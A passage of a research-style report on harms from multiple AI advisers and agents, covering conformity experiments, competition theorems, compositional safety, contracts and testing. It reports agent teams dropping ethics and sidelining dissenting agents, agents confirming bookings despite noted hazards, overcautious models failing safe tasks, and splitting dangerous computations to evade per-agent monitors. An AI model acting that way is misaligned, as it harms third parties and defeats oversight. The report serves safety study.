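Every group read the same scripted arguments. In one group a single agent presented all of them, and in the others three or five agents took turns. GPT-4 added only short replies, such as a follow-up question. Differences between the groups should therefore come from the number of speakers rather than what they said.

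Participants rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after the discussions. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while people who faced one agent moved an average of 0.16 points away from it. The gap of 0.67 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a short chat. The gap appeared in discussions of video games but not of self-driving cars.

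Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that some participants felt so pressured by five opposing agents that they resisted changing their minds. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the others, and age was related to how people reacted, so the comparison between three and five agents is hard to interpret.

The share of people who felt pressure to agree rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One participant compared the five agents to a high-school clique. Some of this pressure may have come from a separate host agent that ran the discussion, because two participants recalled it pointing out that the other agents all agreed. Someone who uses an assistant, a watch and a navigation app has no host to point out that all three agree.

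In *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), people discussed two paintings with either one or five agents, and the five agents shifted opinions significantly more. The subject may explain the different result for five agents, since people may hold their views on an unfamiliar painting less firmly than those on a social issue. Changing an opinion about a painting also rarely harms anyone.

### Majorities and dissenters

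Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how much the agents agreed with one another. Each of 127 participants discussed one question of value, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, and one factual claim, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". Three agents running on GPT-4o took part in one of three arrangements:

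- in the majority condition, all three opposed the participant throughout;
- in the minority condition, one opposed the participant and two agreed;
- in the spreading condition, one opposed the participant at first, a second joined it in the third of four rounds, and the last joined in the fourth.

Participants marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 at the start and after each round. On questions of value, the size of the shifts did not depend on the arrangement. On factual claims, a unanimous majority moved opinions the most, and the statistically significant differences from the other arrangements ranged from 0.67 to 1.06 standard deviations.

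That measure counts movement in either direction. When Lee and Lee accounted for direction, they found no reliable difference between the arrangements on either type of question. On factual claims, 46% of participants switched sides at least once when facing a majority, compared with 26% when facing a lone dissenter and 37% when dissent spread, but these differences could be due to chance.

The agents chose their sides according to the participant's first answer, whether or not it was correct. Someone who knew that koalas are not bears could face three agents arguing that they are, while someone who thought they were bears would be corrected. The results show how much people changed their views, but not whether those views became more accurate.

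### Questions with a right answer

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured accuracy in *More Isn't Always Better*. Their 348 participants, recruited online in Japan, each made 50 predictions from short profiles. Depending on the group, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. For each prediction, they answered, read the AI advice, and could then change their answer.

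In the main experiment, 260 people had one, three or five advisers. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o put the model's reasons into words. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

Three advisers improved accuracy more than one did on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

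The effect of agreement is clearer when a participant's first answer differed from the advice. With three advisers, "the advice" means the majority's answer.

| Participant's response | Task | One adviser | Three advisers, split 2 to 1 | Three advisers, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | Income | 49% | 60% | 21% |
| | Reoffending | 73% | 75% | 42% |
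| | Dating | 56% | 65% | 32% |
| Switched to the right answer when the advice was right | Income | 59% | 46% | 90% |
| | Reoffending | 36% | 31% | 54% |
| | Dating | 42% | 37% | 59% |

People gave up right answers far more often when all three advisers were wrong. Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that advice can be tolerable from one system but damaging from several. The exact percentages are uncertain because they varied widely from person to person.

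Unanimous advice also corrected more mistakes. Among participants who initially disagreed with the advice, the share who ended up right was at least as high after a unanimous panel as after a split one. Following a consensus was therefore not harmful on average in this experiment, but it would be more harmful if the advisers were wrong together more often.

A single dissent among five advisers made participants less likely to follow the majority on two of the three tasks. But when the advisers split three to two, participants were no more accurate than they had been before the advice, and some described disagreement among advisers as confusing.

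In a second experiment, 88 people received advice from three advisers with photographs, names and a conversational tone. These features made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the advice.

### Weighing agreement or yielding to it

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for following a group. In *informational influence*, people treat the group's agreement as evidence about what is true. In *normative influence*, they go along to fit in or avoid standing out. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments, which Tsuchiya and Baba cite, everyone else in the room gave the same plainly wrong answer to a simple visual question, and participants went along with it in 37% of trials on average.

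It can be reasonable to give weight to agreement among advisers, but giving in because one is outnumbered does not make a person more accurate. The experiments give mixed evidence about which of the two happens with AI. In the study by Song and colleagues, participants reported more normative influence (pressure to conform) from several agents than from one, but no more informational influence (treating the agents' views as evidence). When the agents disagreed with participants, the normative score averaged 3.8 out of 7 with three or five agents and 2.9 with one.

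In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, one participant wrote that the majority seemed more correct, and another felt obliged to go along with it. But average ratings of pressure never rose above 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The team also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI more intelligent, switched their answers more often. Only three of the 18 correlations in the main experiment were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

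The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. A debate about self-driving cars has no agreed right answer, so people have less reason to treat a consensus as evidence. In Lee and Lee's study, the majority moved opinions more than the other arrangements only on factual claims, which is also more consistent with informational influence than with a simple wish to fit in.

A direct test would be to tell half the participants that all the advisers run on the same model. People who were treating the advisers' agreement as evidence should then give it less weight, while people who were yielding to the number of advisers would have no reason to change.

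### Three advisers built on one model

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, and each adviser is right 70% of the time. An adviser says yes with probability 0.7 if yes is correct and 0.3 if no is correct. By Bayes' rule, one yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

If three advisers make their errors independently, three yeses multiply the odds by (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7. If the three are copies that always give the same answer, the second and third add no information, so the multiplier stays at about 2.3.

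Real advisers may fall somewhere in between. Suppose they give one common answer to half of all questions and answer the rest independently. The chance that all three say yes is then

- 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7³ = 0.5215 if yes is correct;
- 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.1635 if yes is wrong.

The multiplier is 0.5215/0.1635, or about 3.2. The table applies these multipliers to two users, one undecided and one who starts 80% sure the answer is no.

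| Advice | Chance of yes, undecided user | Chance of yes, user who was 80% sure of no |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser says yes | 70% | 37% |
| Three copies say yes | 70% | 37% |
| Three advisers that share half their answers say yes | 76% | 44% |
| Three independent advisers say yes | 93% | 76% |

The user who leaned towards no should switch only if the advisers are independent. If the advisers copy one another even partly, their agreement loses most of its value. The calculation also assumes that the user's opinion rests on evidence the advisers did not use.

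A user often cannot tell which row of the table applies. Apps with different names may run on the same model, and models from different companies may make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same material. Advisers that can read one another's answers may also converge on a single answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that AI agents sometimes do this.

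Shared errors may also help explain why five advisers did no better than three in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. If advisers with 70% accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with three and 84% with five. But all the advisers had learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors may have overlapped even though the team chose models whose predictions varied. The two extra advisers may have helped little both because they added little new information and because participants found the disagreements confusing.

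### What the experiments leave open

In each experiment, one team designed all the agents and presented them in a single interface. The three larger studies recruited people online for sessions of 30 to 50 minutes. They measured opinions within the session, so it is unclear whether the changes lasted. In ordinary life, users get advice from separate apps over hours or days. The pressure might be weaker without a group chat, or stronger because separate brands look independent.

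To show harm, a study has to measure whether people's decisions got worse, as Tsuchiya and Baba did for simple predictions. A change of opinion is not enough, because it can leave a person better off, as when someone learns from three agents that koalas are marsupials. None of these studies followed people who acted on advice about their own health, money or work.

### How competition could protect a user

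Consulting several advisers could also protect a user from the faults of each. Collina, Goel and colleagues prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025, accepted at ICML 2026) that several AIs whose faults offset one another can serve a user nearly as well as one perfectly aligned AI, even if none of them is well aligned.

The theorem describes preferences with *utility functions*, which give a score to each action in each possible situation. The advisers know something about the situation that the user does not, and each tries to steer the user towards actions that its own function scores highly. The main condition is that some weighted mixture of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's. If u is the user's utility and Uᵢ is adviser i's, there must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

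|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every situation y. The number ε is the largest remaining mismatch.

The paper illustrates this with a doctor whose AI advisers each favour one company's drugs. A made-up version needs only two advisers. The doctor must choose between drugs X and Y, and each drug's maker supplies an adviser. An adviser's score is the benefit to the patient, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its maker's drug. One patient would do slightly better on Y:

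| Prescription | Benefit to patient | Score of X's adviser | Score of Y's adviser | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The average score is always 0.1 above the patient's benefit. Setting c to −0.1 removes the difference, so ε is 0 even though both advisers are biased.

Suppose both advisers hide a test result that favours Y, and the doctor prescribes X. Y's adviser then scores 0.5, but it could score 0.8 by revealing the result. When a result favours X, X's adviser likewise scores higher by revealing it, so the doctor learns which drug is better in either case.

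The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the advisers are in an equilibrium, where none can raise its own score by changing only its own behaviour. Any one of them could have behaved like a perfectly aligned adviser, and the user would then have made the best choice. Because no adviser gains by doing this, each scores at least as much in the equilibrium as it would from the user's best choice, and the same is true of the weighted mixture of their scores. The mixture differs from the user's utility by at most ε in each of these two outcomes, so the user loses at most 2ε.

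Collina and colleagues prove the same limit for a user who evaluates all the advisers and then consults only the best one. They also tested whether mixtures come closer to people's preferences than single AIs do. They gave one model 100 variations of a prompt asking it to rate films, then searched for the weighted mixture that best matched average human ratings. The mixture's squared error was at least 71% lower than that of the best single variation. In a similar test on ethical judgements the reduction was about 52%, but an AI model also supplied the judgements used in place of human ones.

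These tests only partly support the condition. They measured average error, while the theorem as stated limits the error for every action and situation. A plain average of the film ratings did worse than the best single variation, so the weights matter. The theorem does not require the user to know the weights, but someone who averages several answers equally gets no guarantee from it.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* also simulates small markets with up to six advisers. The user never did worse than the theorem predicted, and in most cases adding a second adviser significantly improved the user's outcome. The paper reports that competition does not always help when the mixture condition fails.

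### When separately made products fail the conditions

The first version of the theorem, in which the user talks to every adviser, makes several other assumptions:

- Each adviser commits in advance to a fixed way of conversing, and the user knows what it is and responds in the best possible way.
- The user and the advisers' makers start with the same probabilities for the possible situations.
- All the advisers have the same information, and a perfectly aligned adviser could tell the user enough to identify the best action.
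- The makers have reached an equilibrium, although equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler settings.
- Each maker cares about what the user does, not about whether the user chooses its product.

Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized" and list what it demands of the user and the makers as a weakness. The user in the theorem would recognise three copies of one model and count them as one, while the people in the experiments had no such knowledge of their advisers. Collina and colleagues also proved a similar guarantee for a user who sometimes picks a slightly worse action, but it requires more assumptions about the information and allows a larger loss.

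A bias that all the advisers share is a more basic problem, because no mixture can cancel it. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, which would give the same patient a benefit of 0.8. Both companies would lose a sale, so both advisers score this option at only 0.5. If the doctor prescribes Y, not knowing that the patient would recover untreated, the advisers score the outcome at 0.6 and 0.8. Telling the doctor would lower both scores to 0.5, so neither adviser has a reason to do it, and the patient gets 0.6 instead of 0.8.

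The smallest possible ε is now 0.2, so the theorem shows only that the loss is at most 0.4. Adding more drug companies with the same bias against prescribing nothing could never reduce ε below 0.15.

Random errors are easier to cancel. If each adviser's utility varies independently around the user's, Collina and colleagues show that the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of advisers exceeds

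ln(2mn/δ) / (2ε²),

where m is the number of actions and n the number of situations. With 3 actions, 10 situations, an ε of 0.1 and 95% certainty, this gives 355 advisers. The formula is cautious and fewer might be enough, but copies of one model do not count as separate advisers. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) likewise notes that the guarantee depends on the models being diverse enough.

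Separately made products can share a bias without any coordination. Companies that profit from frequent use may all build assistants that encourage it, and those that train on users' approval may all produce assistants that flatter. Someone who consulted three such assistants about quitting a job could get the same bad advice from each, and would have less reason to doubt it than if only one had given it.

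The walker's three products fail the condition in another way. The assistant's score might depend on punctuality, the watch's on activity and the navigation app's on travel time. If none of these scores falls when the walker overheats, no weighted mixture of them will reflect that danger. The products also advise on different parts of the trip, so nothing prompts one to correct another's advice. Adding more navigation apps that score only travel time would not help, but a single adviser that also scored heat strain could help if the walker asked it about the whole trip.

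## AI agents that are safe alone and harmful together

An AI agent can book, pay and send messages itself instead of only advising its user, so two agents can together cause harm before their user makes another decision. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking each agent separately cannot rule this out in general.

### The smallest counterexample

Spera describes an agent by its *capabilities*, the things it can do, such as searching for flights or checking visa requirements. Some capabilities make others possible. In the paper's example of a trip to Paris, the software can book a flight only after it has both worked out the best price and checked the visa rules. This is a *conjunctive dependency*, in which an outcome needs two or more capabilities together.

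To check an agent, an engineer lists its capabilities, adds everything they make possible, and repeats this with the longer list until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if the final list contains no forbidden outcome.

The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

| Starting capabilities | Final list | Verdict |
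|---|---|---|
| u₁ | u₁ | Safe |
| u₂ | u₂ | Safe |
| u₁ and u₂ | u₁, u₂, f | Unsafe |

The remailer and automatic reply that exposed Bob's real address fit this pattern. u₁ is forwarding mail from his substitute address, u₂ is sending a reply from his real address to every message, and f is revealing his identity to an anonymous correspondent.

Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph, in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second. Such a graph cannot represent the counterexample, in which u₁ and u₂ give access to f only in combination. If no arrow leads to f, the graph wrongly shows the combination as safe. An arrow to f from either u₁ or u₂ wrongly shows the agent with that capability as dangerous by itself. An engineer could add an artificial point meaning "u₁ and u₂", but it would not correspond to a real capability. Spera instead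 uses a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several capabilities.

A tester who ran both agents together would still find f. But if the rule required three capabilities, every pair of agents would also pass, as the walker's three products did.

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a combination must be safe if each part is. The proof does not show how often real combinations are harmful. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, since logicians and security researchers already knew of similar failures.

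The paper reports at least one conjunctive dependency in 42.6% of 900 records of AI agents using several tools, drawn from two public collections. Many of these dependencies are ordinary requirements like the price and the visa check, so the figure doesn't measure the rate of harm. Spera plans to repeat the count on two more collections.

The model also leaves out the danger of removing a protection, as Uber did when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In the model, capabilities can only add danger, so removing one can never make a safe system unsafe.

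### Agents approved one at a time

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) construct a different example with numbered senders and receivers. Each sender sends its own number. Each receiver runs a dangerous program if its own number arrives and otherwise stops. Every agent is safe alone, because a sender only sends a number and a receiver without a sender gets no message. A sender and a receiver are dangerous together exactly when their numbers match.

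Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both must be on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also safe together, so they must be on it too. The list then contains sender 1 and receiver 1, which are dangerous together, so no such list can exist. The regulator could still approve only the senders, but that would exclude many safe pairs.

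Monitoring each agent separately has a related weakness. One agent can carry out the first half of a dangerous computation and pass the result to another, which completes it. A monitor with access to only one agent finds a harmless program, even if it could recognise the complete dangerous program without error. A monitor with access to both agents could put the halves together, but Franco and Gershenson point out that the agents may belong to different parties with their own safeguards. They suspect that such combinations will become common when agents certified under different procedures interact, but the paper offers no data on this.

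The receivers pass when tested alone only because the test sends them no messages. A stricter tester could send every number and find the dangerous one. If there are too many possible messages to try, the tester could ask the maker which ones the agent can safely accept.

### Contracts between components

Engineers have developed that idea into the *assume-guarantee contract*, which specifies what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees as long as the assumption holds. Checking each component separately can then be enough, provided the components' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions.

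Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of an AI agent that issues refunds. The agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and it guarantees that it will refund only amounts within the authorised limit. If M is the set of things the agent might do, A the set of situations in which its assumption holds, and G the set in which it keeps its guarantee, the agent meets its contract when

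M ⊆ G ∪ (not A).

In words, whatever the agent does, either it keeps the guarantee or the assumption has failed.

Suppose that the policy service has a contract too, which guarantees valid authorisations. Engineers then need three checks:

1. The service meets its own contract.
2. The agent meets its own contract.
3. The service's guarantee covers the agent's assumption.

If all three succeed, the engineers know, without having run the two components together, that no refund will exceed the authorised limit. They can later replace the agent with another that meets the same contract and leave the service unchanged.

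A contract could also have protected Bob. The remailer's contract would state the assumption that nothing at his real address automatically answers forwarded mail. The automatic reply's contract could not guarantee this, so comparing the two would reveal the problem before Bob used either service. This does not contradict Spera's proof, which concerns separate checks that leave out what each component requires of the others.

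Xiao and colleagues turn contracts into a program that checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. The program distinguishes a broken assumption from a broken guarantee, which shows whether the policy service or the agent was at fault.

Guarantees can also be probabilities. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a care robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it. One layer of software checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. A second checks the surroundings and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A third prevents collisions and limits the force of the robot's arm. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption. If each holds with a probability of 99%, all three hold with a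 probability of at least

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97,

even if one failure makes another more likely. When the company updates the robot's AI model, it has to measure these probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues have not yet extended the method to several agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, likewise finds that they concentrate on the order of an agent's actions and its use of tools, and neglect collusion between agents.

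### Why contracts rarely cover effects on a person

The contracts of Xiao and colleagues can refer only to what software can detect when an agent uses a tool, such as the tool's name, the amount of a payment, the user's permissions or the words in a message. A contract can easily set a limit of two bookings a day, but it can't easily require that the user not overheat, because no tool reports overheating.

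The assumptions are just as difficult. The maker of the walker's assistant might write that the user can reach each meeting without dangerous exertion. That depends on the watch, the route, the weather and the user's health. The navigation app's maker cannot guarantee it without knowing the deadline, and the assistant's maker may not know that the user owns a watch. The user is not a component, so nothing guarantees that they will slow down when it gets hot.

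A maker could also choose an assumption so demanding that its product rarely breaks its contract. If the assistant's contract assumes that the user always travels comfortably, the walker's collapse violates that assumption, so the assistant has still met its contract.

Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts in which a small breach of an assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. This requires measuring the size of a breach. Engineers can do that for speed or force, but nobody has a suitable measure for the meaning of a plan written in ordinary language.

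### Teams that meet the goal and drop the ethics

Without contracts, the remaining option is to run the agents together and observe what they do. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with teams whose members all ran on the same model. They compared each team with a single agent running on that model across 12 tasks.

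Ten tasks were set in a simulated consultancy. A client asked for a business proposal, and agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern e-mailed one another until one of them wrote it. Each scenario drew on an enforcement action by a US federal agency, usually against a company. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its proposal. An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and ethics, using standards from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

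The other two tasks were programming projects in which the goals conflicted. In one, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views, but the false articles in its data attracted more views than the true ones. In the other, they wrote a policy for treating possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The ethics score fell with each false article recommended or sepsis case missed.

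The researchers ran each consultancy scenario 15 times and each programming task 50 times. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
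| Sepsis policy | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. The ethics gap was largest in the consultancy, but only about 22% of it came from single agents refusing the job more often, which earned them a perfect ethics score. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' work less ethical (0.38) than the single agents' (0.72).

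In one scenario, a bank wanted higher profits from consumer loans. Its most profitable customers included poorer households and members of some minority communities, who often extended their loans or paid late fees. The single agent refused to target them and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. A team of agents proposed finding customers in postal areas with household incomes below $45,000, steering them towards repeated refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. The single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35, according to the blog post of the same title.

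The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents objected, but others ignored their e-mails and then left the objectors out of later ones. Review did not reliably help. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the reviewing agent approved the strategy despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

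The gap depended heavily on the model. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, nearly closed it in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, single agents and teams both scored 0.213 higher on ethics with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1, so the gap stayed the same. However, a team of Opus 4.5 agents scored higher on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams of GPT-5-mini often did worse than a single agent on business because they failed to send or format their e-mails correctly.

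Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with different hierarchies, mixes of roles and lines of communication. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had the most influence on a consultancy's ethics, and its structure mattered much less. Rearranging who reports to whom is therefore unlikely to fix a team whose members drop ethical concerns.

These teams differ from the walker's three products. Their members shared a goal and exchanged messages, and one group of researchers designed all the teams. The people at risk were borrowers, patients and news readers, not the client who gave the instructions. The researchers also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the gaps do not indicate how teams behave in ordinary work. Still, the study shows that a model that behaves well when it handles a whole task may not behave well when it handles only part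 of one, and each of the walker's products handles only part of a trip.

### Harmless screens and a harmful booking

Divided work is not the whole problem. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents that had access to all the facts. These were *computer-use agents*, which operate ordinary programs by reading the screen, clicking and typing. In one task, a user asks the agent to handle a colleague's e-mail requesting a spa session for a client named Mei. The client record shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. Another page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40°C. Each page is harmless by itself, and none contains a warning.

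SEAM has 150 such conflicts. Each is used in four tasks, with the fact about the person in a different place each time, for a total of 600 tasks. Every task comes in several versions. In one, the water is at 32°C, so the same booking is safe. In another, the user's instruction includes a sentence that states both facts. SEAM uses server records, not an AI grader, to check whether the agent confirmed the dangerous booking.

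The researchers showed single pages to human annotators to check that the pages were harmless on their own. The annotators flagged 2 of 144 pages from harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from safe tasks. Annotators who judged whole tasks would not have made any of the harmful bookings as asked.

| Agent | Dangerous bookings, facts on separate screens | Dangerous bookings, user states the hazard | Safe version completed |
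|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models (10 configurations) | 17.5–91.6% | 1.1–22.0% | 91.8–99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, no extended reasoning | 0.7% | 0.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |

The proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI rarely made a dangerous booking, but three of the five configurations completed fewer than two-thirds of the safe tasks. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort usually ran out of steps before it finished, so it caused little harm mostly because it failed to act. At low effort, both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol avoided nearly all the harm and still completed about four-fifths of the safe tasks, which shows that an agent can combine the facts without refusing everything.

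The other models failed even though they opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs. When Zhou and colleagues showed DeepSeek models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the versions that reason before answering recommended stopping in 90–97% of the harmful tasks. Some agents wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the booking, and one DeepSeek version did so in 81–87% of the runs in which it caused harm.

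The warning was much more effective in the user's instruction than in the colleague's e-mail. In four DeepSeek configurations, agents made the dangerous booking in 0.9–17.0% of runs when the warning was in the instruction, and in 7.4–58.3% when the same sentence was in the e-mail. A general reminder to check the screen for hazards helped less than a specific warning. The reminder lowered one DeepSeek model's rate from 77.6% to 55.5% without extended reasoning, and from 50.0% to 28.3% with extended reasoning.

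The agents also ignored limits unrelated to safety. When Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the safety limits with spending limits, the same DeepSeek model broke at least 92.6% of them when they appeared only on screen. An AI product may therefore give too little weight to a heat warning from another company's watch, even if it could explain the danger when asked.

SEAM tests one agent, not several products, and the person at risk takes no part in the conversation. People who arrange their own day can tell the agent about a health problem, which worked well in these tests, but they have to know that the problem matters. The walker, for example, could have mentioned a heart condition but might not have known that the route was steep.

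In the tasks behind the results quoted so far, the agent had to pass through the page with the fact about the person. In a quarter of the tasks, that fact was in a separate e-mail that the agent did not need to open for the job, which is closer to the case of separate products. Without extended reasoning, the DeepSeek model never opened the e-mail and made the dangerous booking in 98.7% of runs. With extended reasoning, it opened the e-mail in 6% of runs and made the booking in 92.7%. A newer version of the model, with reasoning, opened the e-mail in 48% of runs, and the harm rate was 14% when it did, compared with 88% when it did not. The walker's assistant would have to check the watch's app for signs of strain and the navigation app for the slope, and it may not have permission to open either.

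## Testing products that no one designed to work together

An assistant without permission to open the watch's app or the map cannot check for conflicts with them, so someone else has to run the products together. If the three products have ten on-off settings between them, trying every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests, and each further setting would double that number. But six well-chosen tests are enough to try every pair of settings in all four ways: both off, both on, and each on without the other.

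### Six tests for ten settings

In test 1, every setting is off. There are ten ways to choose three of the other five tests, so a tester can switch on each of the ten settings in a different group of three. Any two settings are then on together at least once, because two groups of three chosen from five tests must overlap. Each setting is also on at least once without the other, because their groups differ.

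A set of tests like this is called a *covering array*. It is a table with a row for each test and a column for each setting, in which any t columns contain every possible combination of their values at least once. The number t is the array's strength, so an array that covers all pairs has strength 2. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give a small example with three switches and four tests. Here it is with the walker's three products as the switches and the made-up risks from the start of the report:

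| Test | Assistant | Watch | Navigation app | Heat illnesses per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | 1 |
| 2 | Off | On | On | 6 |
| 3 | On | Off | On | 4 |
| 4 | On | On | Off | 5 |

The four tests cover every pair, but none runs all three products together, so the risk of 30 never appears. Because each product can be on or off, covering every three-way combination requires eight tests.

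The reduction in tests is larger with more settings. In the NIST guide, 13 tests cover every triple of ten on-off settings, and 33 tests cover every triple of 34 settings, for which a complete check would take about 17 billion tests. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where v is the number of values each setting can take, t is the strength, and n is the number of settings. Adding settings therefore adds few tests, while raising the strength by one multiplies the number of tests by about v.

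### How many conditions a software failure needs

The right strength depends on how many conditions must coincide for real software to fail. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted the conditions behind 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier counts. The NIST guide later added more counts. The table shows the share of failures that needed at most the given number of conditions.

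| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA data system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

No failure in any of these systems required a combination of more than six values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page last updated in 2024, still supports this conclusion and recommends testing all combinations of four to six values where strong assurance matters. It adds that even this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

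The figures for medical devices come from 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices in the period. The other 233 records had too little detail to count the conditions behind each failure. A failure that needs many conditions is probably harder to diagnose, so such failures may be more common among the 233. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also limit their argument to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose inputs take a small number of values. The walker's products fit neither description well, because a heat warning is less useful after the user has set out, and a tester would have to divide temperature, slope and distance into a few ranges.

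A "condition" in these counts is also smaller than a product. It might be an altitude of zero or a volume below 2.2. The walker's collapse needs at least five conditions: three active products, a hot day and a steep street. Even an array that covered every combination of three conditions could therefore miss it.

The tester also needs a way to recognise a wrong result, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. None of the three products crashes when the user overheats, so the tester can't rely on the easiest method, which is to wait for a crash.

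Engineers with access to the source code can skip some of this testing and go straight to suspicious pairs. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz, 2021) describes a tool that traces how one feature's data reaches another. In one example, a mail program receives an encrypted message and forwards it as plain text because it doesn't have the new recipient's encryption key. Across three families of programs, the tool predicted all 19 known unwanted interactions when the code stated which combinations were forbidden, and 75% to 100% of them when it did not. But the makers of an assistant, a watch and a map are unlikely to share their code with one another.

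### Rare harms and factorial trials

A covering array runs each combination once, or a few times by accident. That is enough to expose a fault that appears whenever its conditions are met. If a program fails every time pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, a single test with those values will reveal the failure.

A harm that occurs on 30 trips in 10,000 is hard to detect by testing. One trip with all three products has a 99.7% chance of ending without heat illness. A tester would need about 1,000 such trips for a 95% chance of observing even one case, and one case would be weak evidence that the products caused it, since people sometimes collapse in the heat without using any of them.

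Medical researchers deal with this by running a *factorial trial*, in which they randomly assign each person to one of the possible combinations of treatments. Three products make eight groups, one for each row of the risk table at the start of the report. Random assignment makes the groups similar in fitness, age and everything else, apart from chance differences, so a difference in illness larger than chance would explain must come from the products.

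The trial's size depends on what it has to detect. The three-way term adds four of the groups' rates and subtracts the other four. Random error in each rate adds to the variance of the result, whether the rate is added or subtracted. If p is the risk in a group and each group makes n trips, the variance of the estimated term is the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the eight groups. The eight risks add up to 53 per 10,000, so the variance is about 0.00529/n.

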